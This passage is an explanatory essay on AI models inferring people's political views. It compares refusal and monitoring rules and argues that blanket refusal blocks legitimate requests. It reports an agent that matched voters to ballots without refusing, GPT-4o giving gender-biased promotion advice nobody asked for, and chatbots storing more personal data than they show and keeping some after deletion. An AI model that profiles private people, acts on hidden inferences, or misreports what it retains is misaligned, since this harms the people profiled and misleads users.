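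A researcher who classifies anonymised posts may only want a figure for the whole group, such as the share of a gardening forum's members who lean right. But the posts may still be traceable to their authors. Someone can find an author by pasting a distinctive sentence into a search engine, and GPT-4 could often infer where Reddit users lived even after software had removed identifying details. The model should help if the researcher keeps no names and publishes only group figures, but it can't verify either condition.

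When a manager uploads a job applicant's posts and asks a model which party she supports, he has power over a private person who hasn't agreed to this and may never find out. If she doesn't find out, she can't correct a wrong guess. If the model refuses, he loses no information he needs to judge whether she can do the job. For jobs where politics does matter, such as organising for a party, he can ask her openly.

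Other safeguards would do little to protect this applicant. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review an AI's hiring recommendations and that the employer tell applicants AI played a part. The manager could do the review himself, and his notice wouldn't have to mention politics.

All the same objections apply when an official uploads the public posts of 40,000 named residents and asks for a list sorted by party, and the official may also control permits, passports or the police. Asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because many residents wouldn't feel free to refuse their government. In an American state with party registration, the official could already look up many residents' parties, so the model would mainly add guesses about people who had chosen not to register with a party.

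### Four possible rules

A company could tell its model to always refuse to infer people's politics, to never refuse, or to refuse only when the request concerns an identifiable private person who hasn't consented. It could also let the model answer and rely on monitoring customers' accounts for misuse.

| Request | Always refuse | Refuse for private people without consent | Rely on monitoring | Never refuse |
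|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's own blog posts | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Senators' speeches | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Anonymised posts | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| An applicant's posts | Refuses | Refuses | Answers, probably unnoticed | Answers |
| 40,000 named residents | Refuses | Refuses | Answers until the company notices | Answers |

Always refusing is the simplest rule, because the model doesn't have to judge people's reasons for asking. But it blocks three reasonable requests to stop two bad ones, and the reasonable ones are probably much more common. It would also be hard to follow strictly, because a model can hardly summarise a speech in favor of tax cuts without giving some idea of the speaker's politics.

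The case for never refusing is that people infer each other's politics all the time, and a guess does no harm until someone acts on it. On this view, the law should punish an employer who rejects an applicant for her politics, but should not restrict the guess. This works only where the rejection is illegal and the applicant can find out the reason for it. In most private American workplaces this is legal, and even where it isn't, she could seldom prove why she was rejected.

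Monitoring can catch patterns that don't show up in a single conversation, such as one account submitting 40,000 names. An account that submits ten posts by one applicant wouldn't stand out. Google combines automated systems with human review to find misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Anthropic may warn customers, or slow or suspend their access. But these steps come after the model has answered, and the official keeps the list. Monitoring also requires the company to examine its customers' conversations, some of them political, to protect other people's political privacy.

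Refusing to infer a private person's politics without that person's consent gives a sensible result in all five cases if the model knows the facts, but often it won't. The manager can claim that the posts are his own, or leave out the applicant's name. The model has to rely on clues such as a résumé attached to the posts, and it will make mistakes, refusing some legitimate requests and granting some that it should refuse.

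Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to infer someone's politics, and 100 of them want to profile a private person without consent. If the model refuses 70 of those 100 requests and 5 percent of the other 900, it blocks 45 legitimate requests to stop 70 bad ones. That seems a fair trade if a mistaken refusal wastes a few minutes of a blogger's time and a bad request that gets through could lose an applicant a job. The trade would look worse if only 10 of the 1,000 people wanted to profile someone without consent, because the model would then block about 50 legitimate requests to stop 7 bad ones.

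A company could combine this rule with monitoring. The model would refuse the manager, and monitoring might catch an official who asked about residents one at a time to avoid a refusal.

### Would a refusal achieve anything?

If ChatGPT refuses to infer someone's politics, a manager can download Llama-3.1-8B, which did about as well as GPT-4o in some of Lee and colleagues' comparisons. A security service would use a model like that from the start. But many managers would use the chatbot they already had open, and some, though nobody knows how many, would give up if it refused. A manager who went looking for a model that would do it would also find it harder to claim later that he hadn't realised he was doing anything wrong.

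People can disguise their requests too. The manager could ask about the applicant's "values" and work out her party from the answer. Someone using an agent could break the job into innocent-looking steps, and the coding agent that matched Georgia voters to their ballots never refused. A partial remedy is to apply the rule to what the model writes as well as what the user asks. If a manager asks only about culture fit, the model can leave the applicant's politics out of its description. This wouldn't stop a determined manager, but it would keep others from receiving a political label they hadn't asked for.

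A strict rule would also hamper research, including the research that revealed the problem. Lee and colleagues, for example, inferred Reddit users' party without their consent. Google, OpenAI and Meta can all allow exceptions to their rules, but case-by-case exceptions let a company choose who studies its product. OpenAI's policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so a professor who checked whether ChatGPT would profile job applicants might violate it. However, He and colleagues (2025) noted that OpenAI protected safety testing done in good faith. A standing exemption for anonymised data would be fairer than case-by-case permission. Researchers who only want to test refusals can use invented people, as Sun and colleagues did.

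A model may refuse to state a guess and still act on it, which is a harder problem. He et al. played recordings of 43 synthetic voices to GPT-4o, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65 percent of the male voices and 35 percent of the female ones, although nobody had asked about gender. Some variations of the test showed little or no bias. Politics could affect a model's judgments in the same way, since Tam found that a model contained information about party that its answers didn't reveal. ChatGPT's answers also leaned slightly toward users' own parties when its memory was on.

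A refusal could even make the bias harder to detect. The best evidence Maya, the imaginary applicant, could hope to find was the phrase "progressive instincts" in the vendor's files. A model trained never to write such a phrase might still give her a low score and leave her with no evidence of bias.

It would be safer not to give the model a person's posts at all. For voice recordings, He and colleagues recommend this approach, based on the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the information it needs for its job. An interview tool could read a transcript without hearing the speaker, and a hiring tool could read an applicant's résumé without seeing ten years of their posts.

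### Removing the clues

People can also try to remove political clues from their writing before anyone feeds it to a model. Staab and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could infer traits from Reddit comments, then proposed using language models to anonymise text. One model infers the writer's traits and identifies the clues, another rewrites the text to remove them, and the process repeats.

Rewriting a message can remove some of its meaning. "I charged my Rivian before the Taylor Swift concert" could become "I charged my car before the concert", which is less specific but still makes sense. But someone asking which charger suits a Rivian needs to name the brand. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes removing only the revealing details that are unnecessary to the message. That would leave the brand in the charger question, where it could still hint at the person's politics.

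*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports a test on real Reddit comments in which its method cut the accuracy of open models' guesses about personal traits to below 5 percent. Only part of the method works on closed commercial models, where the reduction was substantial but apparently smaller. Someone guessing a person's sex blindly would be right about half the time, so if the test included traits like that, the models must often have failed to give a usable answer to score below 5 percent. Another model, or a human reader, might still find clues in the same text.

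None of this shows how well rewriting hides politics. Lee and colleagues' best method relied on only a few of each Reddit user's texts, so changing those might help a lot if the writer knew which ones they were. Wang and Feamster mention browser extensions that highlight personal details before a user sends a message, but software can spot a phone number more easily than a politically revealing taste in music. Photographs can also reveal personal information. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes a benchmark of invented users whose traits include political views. The benchmark labels what both the text and the pictures reveal.

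Rewriting also can't change copies of old posts that other people have saved. And a woman who removes every mention of her car, her church and her favorite singer has given up some of the freedom she wanted to protect.

### Controlling memory and access to posts

Users can delete a chatbot's memory to limit what it knows about them, but some details can remain. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with about 83 personal details each and used their accounts to chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. Although these users never asked the assistants to remember anything, ChatGPT stored about 81 percent of the details and Claude 31 percent. The memory users could inspect showed, on average, about 20 percent less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything and waited 48 hours, all five assistants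 still revealed some details.

In these tests, ChatGPT stored political orientation only after a user pasted in text that contained that detail and a phrase such as "remember". This could happen to someone who just wants a summary of an old email. The users had stated these facts, so Jarin and colleagues measured what assistants keep, not what they infer. Memory controls also cover only a person's own chatbot, so they don't affect what her employer's chatbot can infer from her posts.

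Social networks can make it harder to collect posts in bulk. X's *Restricted use cases* prohibits developers who use its data service from inferring a user's political affiliation or beliefs, running background checks, or profiling individuals. Developers may share the full content of at most 50,000 posts or profiles per day with any one recipient. X allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, but a ban on individual inferences can be hard to reconcile with this permission. Cerina's 2024 election poll, for example, first inferred how each X user would vote and then used those inferences to produce its totals.

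Limits like these could slow an official with 40,000 names, if X noticed violations and enforced the limits. They would do little to stop a manager curious about one applicant, because he can open her profile and copy the posts by hand.
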